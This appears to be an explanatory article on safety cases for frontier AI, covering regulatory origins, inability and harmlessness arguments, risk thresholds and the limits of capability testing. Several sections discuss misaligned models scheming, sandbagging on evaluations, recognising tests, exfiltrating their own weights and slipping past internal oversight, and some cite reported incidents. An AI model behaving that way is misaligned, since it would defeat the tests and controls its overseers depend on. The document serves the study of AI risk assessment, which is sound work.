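# Safety cases for showing that frontier AI models cannot cause catastrophe

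## What is a safety case?

A safety case is an argument, laid out in explicit steps and backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of British nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, mostly because the law required it. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been trying to apply the method to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They are concerned about catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass deaths, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control. A model could enable such harm if, for example, it can give expert help with biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks autonomously. A developer who wants to release a model should be able to explain why it won't enable harm on that scale.

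A safety case can show either that the model lacks the capabilities needed to cause a catastrophe, or that it will not cause one even if it has them.

### Where the method comes from

*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and found that accidents had driven much of the history of safety cases. After the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site, Parliament passed a Nuclear Installations Act that introduced licensing and, with it, the duty to produce a safety case. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases much later, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

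In a safety case, the operator of an installation identifies its hazards, chooses the precautions and argues that they are enough. An independent regulator challenges the argument, and once the regulator accepts it, running the plant in any other way is an offence. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a paper by an Australian offshore-safety official, compares two old British rules. A 1965 regulation forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961 required secure fencing around every dangerous part of a machine, but left the employer to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. Safety cases apply the Factories Act's approach to a whole installation. Britain's nuclear industry still works this way. The licence conditions enforced by the Office for Nuclear Regulation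 (ONR) require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, but ONR leaves the content and level of detail to the licence holder.

Sujan and colleagues point out that certifying an aircraft does not require a safety case, so the common claim in writing on AI that aviation also uses them is only partly right.

### The four parts

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketches each part for an imaginary frontier model.

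The objectives define "safe enough", and they must concern outcomes. A developer who shows that it followed a design standard or used the best available tests has not yet made a claim about harm. In the sketch, the objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

The scope lists the conditions under which the argument holds. The imaginary system has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), anyone with a free online account can use it, and an AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected misuse to staff. Users and developers keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, through better prompts or better software around it, so the scope includes a buffer for a year of such improvements and some additional training. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the argument expires and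 the developer must write a new safety case. The old argument would also no longer apply if the developer published the parameters, making the system an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify.

Evidence means observable facts, such as test results, expert judgements, forecasts and records of company procedures. The British AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), a research plan from the government body that studies risks from advanced AI, also includes failed attacks. If a capable and well-paid team tries to break a safety measure and fails, that is some evidence that the measure works, but only to the extent that the developer can show the team was capable and had good reason to try.

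The arguments connect the evidence to the objectives and distinguish a safety case from a checklist or a test report. If a developer runs forty tests and finds nothing alarming, a test report can end with that result. In a safety case, the developer must also explain why it chose those tests, whether they would have caught a problem had there been one, and why passing them shows that the risk is below the limit. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. So if nobody tested some route to harm, the safety case is incomplete, and the developer cannot count the missing result as a pass.

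Writing out the argument can itself reveal safety problems. Wilkinson describes an operator who, while preparing the safety case for an oil platform built in the 1970s, noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves. The modifications cost about £6 million.

Safety engineers would add that tests should be only a small part of the evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares a frontier model with an aircraft engine. Engineers consider an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and bird-strike tests are one late step among many. Feakins and colleagues, who come to AI from safety engineering, complain that safety cases for AI rely too heavily on the developer finding nothing wrong just before release. The complaint applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who describe the safety case as a document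 that the developer starts during design and keeps updating after release, though they too use the release decision as their main example.

### Breaking a claim into smaller claims

No single piece of evidence could support a claim as large as "this model is safe enough", so the developer splits it into sub-claims that would together make it true, and keeps splitting until evidence can settle each one. Two notations for this structure are common. In goal structuring notation, a diagram runs from a top goal through stated strategies to sub-goals and ends in "solutions", which are references to data or results. In claims, arguments, evidence notation, an explicit argument connects each claim to the sub-claims or evidence that support it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines an argument as the rule that links what is known or assumed to the claim.

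The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* shows how to build such an argument for cyberattacks by listing the ways an attacker could use the model, choosing test tasks to represent each one, and measuring the model on those tasks. The same steps apply to a claim about biology, such as "this model will not help a novice make a biological weapon".

1. The developer has identified the ways in which a novice could use the model for this purpose.
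   - Outside specialists searched for plausible routes that the developer had missed and found none.
   - The list includes the easiest routes, so a model that is no help with anything on it is very unlikely to help with harder ones.
2. On none of these routes does the model raise a novice's chance of success by more than a stated margin.
   - The test tasks are a fair stand-in for the stages at which novices fail.
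   - Novices who used the model did no better on those tasks, within the margin, than novices who had only ordinary internet access.
3. The tests brought out the most that the model can do.
   - The testers used the tools and techniques that a determined user would.
   - The model did not deliberately underperform.
   - The margin leaves room for the improvements that users will probably find after release.

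The specialists' reports, the trial results and the testers' logs are the evidence, and they enter the argument at the lower level. Most of the difficulty is in wording the claims above the evidence. "Help" is too vague, since even a school textbook helps a little, so sub-claim 2 replaces it with "uplift", which is how much the model raises a person's chance of success over what they could do without it. "Novice" also needs a definition. The list doesn't cover trained microbiologists, so the argument would need a separate branch for them.

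A reviewer has to check whether the sub-claims imply the claim above them and whether the evidence supports each sub-claim. A safety case can pass one check and fail the other. For example, the trial with novices might be flawless, but if its tasks tested only planning and not laboratory skill, the top claim would still have no support. Even writers who know the method well can make mistakes here. Feakins and colleagues found that in the Institute's own cyber template, the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why that evidence suffices.

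### Threat models, capability thresholds and frameworks

Each route in the example is a threat model, a path from a model's capability to a catastrophe that specifies the actor, the steps and the harm. In one threat model from the Institute's template, the AI system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Safety engineers begin by listing "hazardous events", which are events that can cause harm and are closely equivalent to threat models. The list is harder to draw up for a frontier model than for a chemical plant, because people use the model for almost anything and nobody can examine every scenario. If the list omits a threat model, the safety argument is incomplete.

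Developers can also use threat models to decide in advance which test results should worry them. A capability threshold is a preset level of capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards (measures that stop a capability from being used for harm) or a new argument. The policy is a frontier safety framework, a published document that links capability thresholds to safeguards and decisions. By 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish one, and four had done so when Buhl and colleagues wrote.

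A framework applies to every frontier model a company builds, whereas a safety case concerns one model in one setting. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe the safety case as a way to test a particular system against its developer's framework. The simplest version would argue that the model falls below every threshold in the framework. That would not meet the standard of the 2024 paper, under which the developer must also justify the framework and explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough to release. Otherwise, a company that had set its thresholds too high could follow its framework fully and still release a dangerous model.

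### What counts as safe enough

The one-in-ten-million limit in the sketch is a risk threshold, a ceiling on the probability of a given harm. It applies per system and per year, so if a hundred systems each ran for ten years exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one such event would be about one in ten thousand.

British safety law adds a middle zone. The operator may not run a system if its risk is above an upper limit, and no one has to do more if the risk is negligible. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it unless the money and effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Sujan and colleagues trace this principle to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee.

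Feakins and colleagues see a difficulty in applying this to AI. Engineers define risk as probability combined with severity, and if the harm is the end of humanity, its severity looks infinite and even a negligible probability becomes intolerable. They propose reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", but this seems to be at best a partial solution, since that test weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it averts, and no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. A workable objective needs a finite harm, such as a number of deaths. Writers on AI do not agree on a figure, so each safety case has to state its own. Feakins and colleagues quote an influential definition of catastrophe that starts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Buhl and colleagues refer to tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, yet set the limit in their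 own sketch at 1,000 deaths.

A developer can also define safety by comparison. A common objective for self-driving cars is to be at least as safe as a human driver. Similarly, an AI developer can ask whether releasing a model unacceptably increases the risk the world already faces. The claim about novices above is of this kind, since it compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Comparisons are easier to test than absolute probabilities, but they can mislead, because a model may be no worse than its predecessor when both are too dangerous, and many small increases in risk add up. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use broad qualitative objectives, or capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk, and hope that later ones will measure risk directly.

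A guarantee would be much stronger than a safety case. Saying literally that a model cannot cause a catastrophe means putting the probability at zero for every user, every later modification and every route to harm, including routes nobody has thought of. A safety case holds only within its scope and on its assumptions. Buhl and colleagues note that its claims are rarely proven with certainty, and that evidence gives reasons to believe them which later findings may override. Wilkinson wrote in 2002 that absolute safety is probably possible only if society does not undertake hazardous activities.

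### Who took the method up for AI

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Institute explained in its 2024 research plan why it chose safety cases. It judged that the models of the time lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough to argue that they were safe from those risks. More capable models might need other kinds of argument. Because developers were taking different approaches to safety, letting each make an argument suited to its own circumstances seemed more promising than imposing a uniform rule. Buhl and colleagues add that it is reasonable to place the burden of proof on developers, because they know more about their models than any regulator does, and because they are few and mostly rich.

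Two companies had already moved toward safety cases. Anthropic's sketch of its policy for more capable models included "affirmative cases", and one of the levels of mitigation in Google DeepMind's framework was a safety case checked by a red team (people who try to break the safety measures).

The AI Security Institute admitted from the start that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024. It has worked instead on "sketches", which are best guesses at the argument for a particular system, and "templates", which are rough arguments for developers to fill in. Its *Safety Cases* page lists five publications between December 2024 and June 2025, including the cyber template and a general paper by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues on how safety cases could help companies keep their promises about frameworks. Two large international reviews, the International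 AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, also discuss safety cases.

Feakins and colleagues doubt that what these groups have adopted should be called safety cases. They argue that AI researchers justify the method by its long use in nuclear power and similar industries, and that this justification fails if the researchers abandon the practices those industries rely on, especially building the argument from the first design decision onward. The Institute would concede part of this, since it calls its cyber template a proof of concept and says that a full safety case would also have to cover matters such as the company's safety culture. The evidence from other industries is also weaker than either side suggests. Sujan and colleagues found that industries had adopted safety cases because making the reasoning explicit seemed clearly better than leaving it implicit, and that nobody had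 shown empirically that regulation based on safety cases works better than regulation without them.

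## Why does the argument divide into two branches?

A model can cause a catastrophe by a given route only if it has the capability the route requires and a failure lets that capability do harm. Someone might get past every safeguard and use the model for an attack, or the model might act destructively without anyone asking it to. A developer can therefore rule out the catastrophe by ruling out either the capability or the failure. In the inability branch of a safety case, the developer argues that the model lacks the capability. In the harmlessness branch, the developer accepts that the model has the capability, or may have it, and argues that it will still not cause a catastrophe.

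For a single threat model, the relation is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(capable) × P(catastrophe | capable)

P(capable) is the probability that the model has the required capability. P(catastrophe | capable) is the probability that the catastrophe happens within, say, a year if the model has it. The equation is exact if the catastrophe cannot happen by this route without the capability. Neither factor can be greater than 1, so the product is never larger than the smaller factor. It is therefore enough to get either factor below the risk limit. Two weaker arguments can also combine into a strong one. If P(capable) is 10% and P(catastrophe | capable) is 1%, the risk is 0.1%.

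A model either has a capability or lacks it, so P(capable) reflects the developer's uncertainty, and good tests should push it towards 0 or 1. P(catastrophe | capable) would stay uncertain even if the developer knew the model perfectly, because it also depends on who tries to misuse the model and how hard they try. The developer has to estimate it assuming the model has the capability. Suppose testers ask a model with safeguards for help with a cyberattack and get nothing useful. The safeguards may have held, or the model may have had no useful help to give. A developer who treats this result as full evidence of both counts it twice, and the product of the two probabilities comes out too low.

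*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version of the split by proposing to test models separately for dangerous capabilities and for the propensity to use them harmfully. Its rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment (the model pursuing aims or using means that its developers did not intend). In the equation, this means setting P(catastrophe | capable) to 1 until somebody gives a reason to lower it.

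Until 2025, companies relied on the inability branch, claiming that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes how, between May and August of that year, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each began to say that its most powerful model might give extremists substantial help with biological weapons, but that its safeguards would prevent this. Stein-Perlman thinks the companies had never properly shown that their earlier models lacked dangerous capabilities either.

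### Harm by people and harm by the model

The harmlessness branch divides again, because a capable model can do harm through the people who use it or through its own behaviour:

P(catastrophe | capable) ≤ P(through misuse | capable) + P(through the model's own behaviour | capable)

The formula uses "at most" because some catastrophes would involve both misuse and misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own parameters out of the company. The sum counts such a case twice, which errs on the side of overestimating the risk.

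Developers separate the two branches because they call for different precautions. To prevent misuse, a company has to stop people from getting dangerous help through its own service and from stealing the parameters, since anyone who has the parameters can remove the safeguards. Neither precaution helps much if the model itself is the adversary.

A model can also do harm by mistake. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They leave mistakes out of their plan because they think ordinary testing works well against them and severe harm from them is much less likely. Shevlane and colleagues also exclude incompetence. This is a reasonable choice for a research agenda, but a safety case has to cover unintended catastrophes too, so it has to argue that catastrophic mistakes are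 unlikely enough.

### Six steps and four kinds of argument

In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) turned this reasoning into a six-step procedure for developers. They call a system safe if the probability that it causes a catastrophe during a fixed "deployment window" is below a threshold, for example 0.1%.

1. Describe the whole system, including the models, the surrounding software and the staff who review flagged outputs, and state the decision, such as giving 1,000 test users access through a chat page.
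2. Replace "no catastrophe" with specific unacceptable outcomes, such as the parameters leaving the company's servers.
3. Justify the assumptions that do not depend on how the models behave, such as the claim that outsiders cannot steal the parameters by themselves.
4. Divide the system, which may contain millions of running copies of a model, into subsystems small enough to analyse. One copy and the filter that checks its outputs could be a subsystem.
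5. Argue that each subsystem is unlikely to bring about an unacceptable outcome alone.
6. Argue that the subsystems are unlikely to bring one about together.

Both branches apply at steps 5 and 6. Inability is harder to show at step 6 than it looks, because a thousand copies that share their results might manage research that a single copy could not. A test of one copy therefore doesn't establish P(capable) for the whole system. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring how the quality of the models' research changes as the number of copies grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000.

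*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* sorts the arguments into four categories and explains them by asking how one might show that a robber will not steal a diamond. In an *inability* argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. The claim has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the developer published the model's parameters and removed every restriction. A *control* argument relies on restrictions the developer places around the model, much as one might rely on the robber being in jail. In a *trustworthiness* argument, the robber could take the diamond but won't, perhaps because he is firmly committed to obeying the law. In a *deference* argument, one hires a security firm and takes the manager's word that the diamond is safe. The manager stands for an AI advisor at least as credible as the human experts who would otherwise judge the case.

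Inability arguments make up the inability branch, and control and trustworthiness arguments belong to the harmlessness branch. Deference fits on neither, because it gives no reason of its own why a model would be safe. A developer could rely on an AI advisor's judgment that another model lacks a capability, or that it has the capability and will not misuse it. The developer would also have to show that the advisor is honest, which requires a trustworthiness argument about the advisor.

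Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the categories in this order as models improve. They rate capability tests as practical and potentially very strong evidence, but weak for very capable systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. None of the sixteen example arguments in their paper gets the top rating on all three of practicality, strength and usefulness for very capable systems.

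### The two branches as a promise

"If X, then Y" is true whenever X is false or Y is true. A company that promises to have strong safeguards if its model is dangerous is therefore promising that at least one branch will hold. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky calls such promises if-then commitments. They also require the developer to delay release or development if it needs time to prepare the safeguards.

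His example concerns chemical and biological weapons. He sets the capability threshold, which he calls a "tripwire", at a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He assumes this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. If a model crosses the tripwire, the developer may release it only in a form from which a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store its parameters where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A developer who cannot meet these conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

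Karnofsky sees a political advantage in making the commitment conditional. People who expect the capability soon can support the commitment because it will soon require safeguards, while people who think the capability will never arrive can support it because it will require little more than testing.

It also helped that developers could test the "if" half. Testers can train a model on a task and see whether it succeeds, which gives them a fair idea of what it could do if it tried. They have no equally good test of what it would choose to do. Early policies were therefore vaguer about the most capable models, and Anthropic's left its higher safety levels to be defined later.

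Safeguards do not guarantee that P(catastrophe | capable) is small. If a model crosses a tripwire, its developer might install safeguards that seem proportionate to the test results and stop there, but the harmlessness branch would then depend on a judgement made in advance. It would be better to repeat the risk tests with the safeguards switched on, to measure the risk that remains. That may be adequate for misuse by customers, but it is less informative about the risk from misalignment when the company's own staff use the model for AI research. For that use, the developer would need to show that its restrictions would hold even if the model worked against them, or have strong evidence that the model is not misaligned.

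### What the numbers demand

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe per year from a model and has identified five threat models. The total risk is at most the sum of the five risks, whether or not they are independent, so the developer can stay within the limit by allowing each threat model 1 in 5,000. It might instead divide the limit unequally, allowing more risk for the threat models that are hardest to rule out.

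Now suppose that, after testing, the developer puts P(capable) at 0.3 for one of the five. Dividing 1 in 5,000 by 0.3 gives 1 in 1,500, so the chance of catastrophe given the capability has to stay below that. Other values of P(capable) give other limits:

| P(capable) | Highest acceptable P(catastrophe \| capable) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 0.03 | 1 in 150 |
| 0.003 | 1 in 15 |
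| 0.0002 | no limit |

Doubt about whether a model has a capability helps a developer little unless the developer can become nearly certain that the capability is absent. A developer who puts the probability that the model has it at 0.3 gets a limit only about three times looser than one who accepts that the model has it. To rely on inability alone, a developer needs to be in the bottom row, where it is 99.98% sure that the capability is missing, and very few tests of any kind justify that much confidence.

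The limit must also account for later models. If each of 20 releases carries an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe while in use, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. At 1 in 100 per release, it would be about 18%. To keep the combined risk at 1 in 1,000, the developer would have to limit each release to about 1 in 20,000. The 0.1% threshold that Clymer and colleagues give as an example applies to one deployment window, so risk could accumulate across windows in the same way.

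Independence is a crude assumption. Clymer and colleagues reject the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for many subsystems running at once, because a developer who catches one model attempting something catastrophic will react. They consider a developer who withdraws every system at the first such discovery. A catastrophe then happens only if some attempt succeeds before the developer catches one, and for independent attempts that probability is

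P(succeeds) / [P(succeeds) + P(caught)]

If an attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 49% chance of discovery, and otherwise fails unnoticed, the estimated chance of eventual success is 2%, however many attempts there are. The naive formula gives 63% for 100 attempts. But 2% may be too low, since a model that fails unnoticed can learn from the failure. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing for this by giving the model some practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

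Similar corrections apply to a series of releases. A near miss with one model may lead the developer to fix the next. But if all 20 safety cases rely on the same flawed test, they could all be wrong.

### Is the division exhaustive?

The two branches cover every possibility for a single, fully specified threat model. If the AI model lacks a capability that the catastrophe requires, the catastrophe cannot happen, and if it has the capability, the remaining question is whether harm follows. Either branch is hard to establish. Failing to show that a model is dangerous does not show that it isn't, and for many current frontier models neither has been shown.

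When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed them, but that it "could not rule out the need" after the model got much better results than its predecessor. It left open the possibility of relaxing the protections if further tests put the model below the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Rather than rely on that judgement alone, it published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage.

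In the middle zone, where a developer cannot bring P(capable) close to zero, it seems right to make the harmlessness argument as though P(capable) were 1. In the example above, this raises the risk estimate by a factor of about three, and the developer may also pay for safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever completely rule out a dangerous capability, because testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do and improvements after release may add to it.

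Writers also disagree about where to draw the line between the two branches. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes two kinds of safeguard under arguments about limited capability, namely a model's trained refusal to answer harmful requests and outside restrictions on a model that could otherwise cause serious harm. Clymer and colleagues would count neither as inability. Their line is more useful because a model that refuses still has the capability, and users can sometimes persuade it to answer or, if they hold the parameters, train the refusal away. If a claim would no longer hold after someone removed every safeguard, it belongs to the harmlessness branch.

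Whether a safety case is labelled an inability case or a control case matters to anyone who relies on someone else's safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse a Google DeepMind argument that its Gemini 2.5 model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims. They played the staff of an imaginary robotics company that wanted the model to write code for its robots. They found that the argument depended on oversight inside Google, which a customer does not get with the model. In their view, this made it a control case rather than an inability case. A true inability case would be very useful to customers, but they think such arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models. They point to the stealth of the OpenAI agents that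 broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

The equation covers one threat model, so the developer has to repeat the argument for each, and may use different branches for different threat models even within one field. The companies that admitted in 2025 that their models might help extremists make biological weapons did not say the same about states, so they needed safeguards against extremists but could still argue inability for states. A model that lacks a necessary skill could still contribute to a catastrophe because, as Shevlane and colleagues point out, a user, a hired worker or another AI system may supply that skill. An inability argument therefore has to address what a particular actor could achieve with the model and any other resources available to them.

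Some harms have no single route to analyse in this way. Shah and colleagues define "structural risks" as harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would not have prevented the harm. There may be no dangerous capability to test for, and each model involved might pass its own safety case. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plans, as do Shevlane and colleagues. Karnofsky likewise thinks if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents.

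The most serious gap is a threat model that nobody has listed. In the worked example, the five shares used up the whole limit of 1 in 1,000, leaving nothing for a sixth threat model. The developer could reserve a sixth share for unlisted risks and allow each listed threat model 1 in 6,000, but it would have no evidence that the unlisted risks fit within their share. Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that the regulator weigh it against the safety case as in a trial. They borrow the idea from the inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The inquiry's author wanted reviewers to concentrate on finding possible failures.

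General arguments offer some protection against threats that nobody has thought of. A model too weak to do much is also too weak to carry out most of these threats, and a reliably trustworthy model would not pursue them on its own initiative. Karnofsky similarly argues that good security for a model's parameters helps against many threat models at once, and probably against some not yet listed. These arguments make a long list of threat models less necessary, but the argument from weakness is ceasing to hold as models improve, and the argument from trustworthiness is the hardest to support with evidence.

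### Not releasing and not building

A developer that can establish neither branch has no safety case, and its remaining option is not to go ahead. Shevlane and colleagues suggest delaying a training run, pausing one already under way or training a smaller model. They also advise companies not to promise customers or investors a release date. In November 2026, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused some internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

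Not releasing a model prevents misuse by customers, but employees may still use it, thieves may take its parameters, and it may misbehave inside the company. Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies can safely release some of the models they have already built, Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* (2026). A company that keeps such a model for its own use therefore still needs a harmlessness argument for that use. It can remove that need only by not building the model or by deleting every copy of it.

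## How can a developer show that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

Most of the evidence for an inability argument comes from tests. Tests show what a model did on particular tasks, but a developer has to show that nobody could get the model to do something dangerous. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), the AI Security Institute's cyber template, sets out the steps from test results to that conclusion for cyberattacks. Each step depends on an assumption that could be false.

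### From cyber risk to a test score

The template's top claim is that releasing the system creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues do not put a number on "unacceptable", because they think nobody can yet convert test scores into a reliable probability of harm. They divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones. Nobody can write tests for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the developer promises to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. This assumes that the developer would notice in time and be willing to withdraw a profitable product. The developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. A response plan also provides no evidence of what the model can do, so the half of the template that covers novel attacks is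 not really an inability argument.

For conventional attacks, the developer lists threat models, such as a technical non-expert attacking critical national infrastructure. In that case, the developer claims that the model cannot raise the attacker to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer has to test at least the easiest threat models, assuming that a model too weak for those is too weak for the rest. This assumption may be less true of models than of people. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that training may give AI systems very different abilities from ours, so the easiest route for a human attacker may not be the easiest for a model. The list may also have gaps because governments keep some methods of attack secret.

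Testers cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe and practical to run and should predict real-world performance. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set covers discovering weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. The assumption is that a model that fails these exercises would also be little help in a real attack. The pass mark matters as much as the tasks. To set it, the developer needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search, but volunteers in a study may not try as hard as real attackers. Goemans and colleagues add that a developer eager to release its model has a reason to pick tasks that the model does badly at.

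The developer then chooses the test settings. The model can work alone, with occasional hints from a tester, or as an assistant to a human participant. Goemans and colleagues want a separate test for each way the attacker might use the model, since an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that does better by itself than the attacker would by chatting with the model. The developer is assuming that the settings cover everything this attacker would try.

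The test results are at the bottom of the argument. A score below the pass mark supports the claims above it only if the score reflects what the model can do. This requires that the testers made no serious mistakes and brought out the model's full ability, and that the model did not hold back.

The template treats each claim as either true or false, although Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions attach probabilities. This would make a large difference, because a developer who is 90% sure of each of the five assumptions (about novel attacks, threat models, proxy tasks, settings and results) can be only 59% sure that all five hold, if they are independent.

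### Bringing out what the model can do

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do, and it can greatly change a test's result. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. After a project called Naptime gave the same model better software to work with, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

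How hard testers should try to draw out a dangerous capability depends on the attacker in the threat model. For a novice, Goemans and colleagues think limited effort may be enough. For a sophisticated attacker, testers should search for the best prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, build agent software around it and fine-tune it on examples of the task. They should repeat this until the gains become small and the model no longer fails for trivial reasons. They should also follow public leaderboards to see how well similar models perform in other people's hands, and give their logs to independent reviewers. Even then, a state might fine-tune the model on a private collection of software flaws that the testers have never seen.

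Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. When a model fails a task, the testers know only that they did not get it to succeed, and they have no principled way to tell when they have elicited everything it can do. A model may even learn a missing skill from material that a user puts in its prompt.

For misuse, a developer can reasonably argue that its testers only need to get more out of the model than attackers can, not find its absolute limit. Testers can fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while most attackers have only the public service. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work in principle against amateurs, though they doubt that the tests of 2024 were good enough, and they are less hopeful about states. The advantage also disappears if someone steals or publishes the parameters. The argument therefore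 no longer rests on inability alone, since a developer who relies on attackers having worse access is relying on a safeguard.

### Margins below the threshold

Goemans and colleagues recommend setting thresholds conservatively, so that later tools can improve a model without making it dangerous. If apprentices solve 40% of the test tasks, and the developer expects improvements after release to multiply the model's score by no more than 1.5, it should treat any score above about 27% as a warning. But the first Naptime result was a fourteenfold gain, and allowing for a gain that large would put the warning level below 3%. Nobody knows in advance which multiplier is right. A company that runs its own service can repeat the tests when new techniques appear and withdraw the model if necessary. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw copies people already have, so the margin has to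 be sufficient for as long as they keep them.

Developers also use margins for models they have not yet trained. They test for precursor capabilities, easier skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and assume that further training is safe while the precursors are absent. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the precursors and the dangerous capability may be small enough for a model to cross between tests, or that both may appear at once. Testing more often helps if the gap is small, but not if they appear together. This may be tolerable for misuse, because a developer that tests again before release can still find the dangerous capability and withhold the model. But a misaligned model could do harm before those tests, during training or inside the company.

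A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that current models were very unlikely to be able to do this. Their main protection is to fine-tune the model on correct solutions, which should make it hard for a model that has the skill to keep failing. Barnett and Thiergart reply that this works only where people have correct solutions to train on, and nobody has examples of an attack that no human has discovered.

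Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less relevant to misuse. If a model holds back with everyone, attackers get the weak performance too. A model that held back only in tests would still be dangerous, but it would have to recognise when it was being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, produced outputs that expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This removes one reason for assuming that they could not hold back in tests, though it is not evidence that they did.

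### What zero successes prove

Suppose that elicitation was perfect and the model still failed a task in 300 independent attempts out of 300. Its true success rate, p, need not be zero. The chance of 300 straight failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. If a model fails all n attempts, the upper limit at this confidence level is roughly 3/n. The developer would need about 100 straight failures to show that the rate is below the 3% in the earlier illustration.

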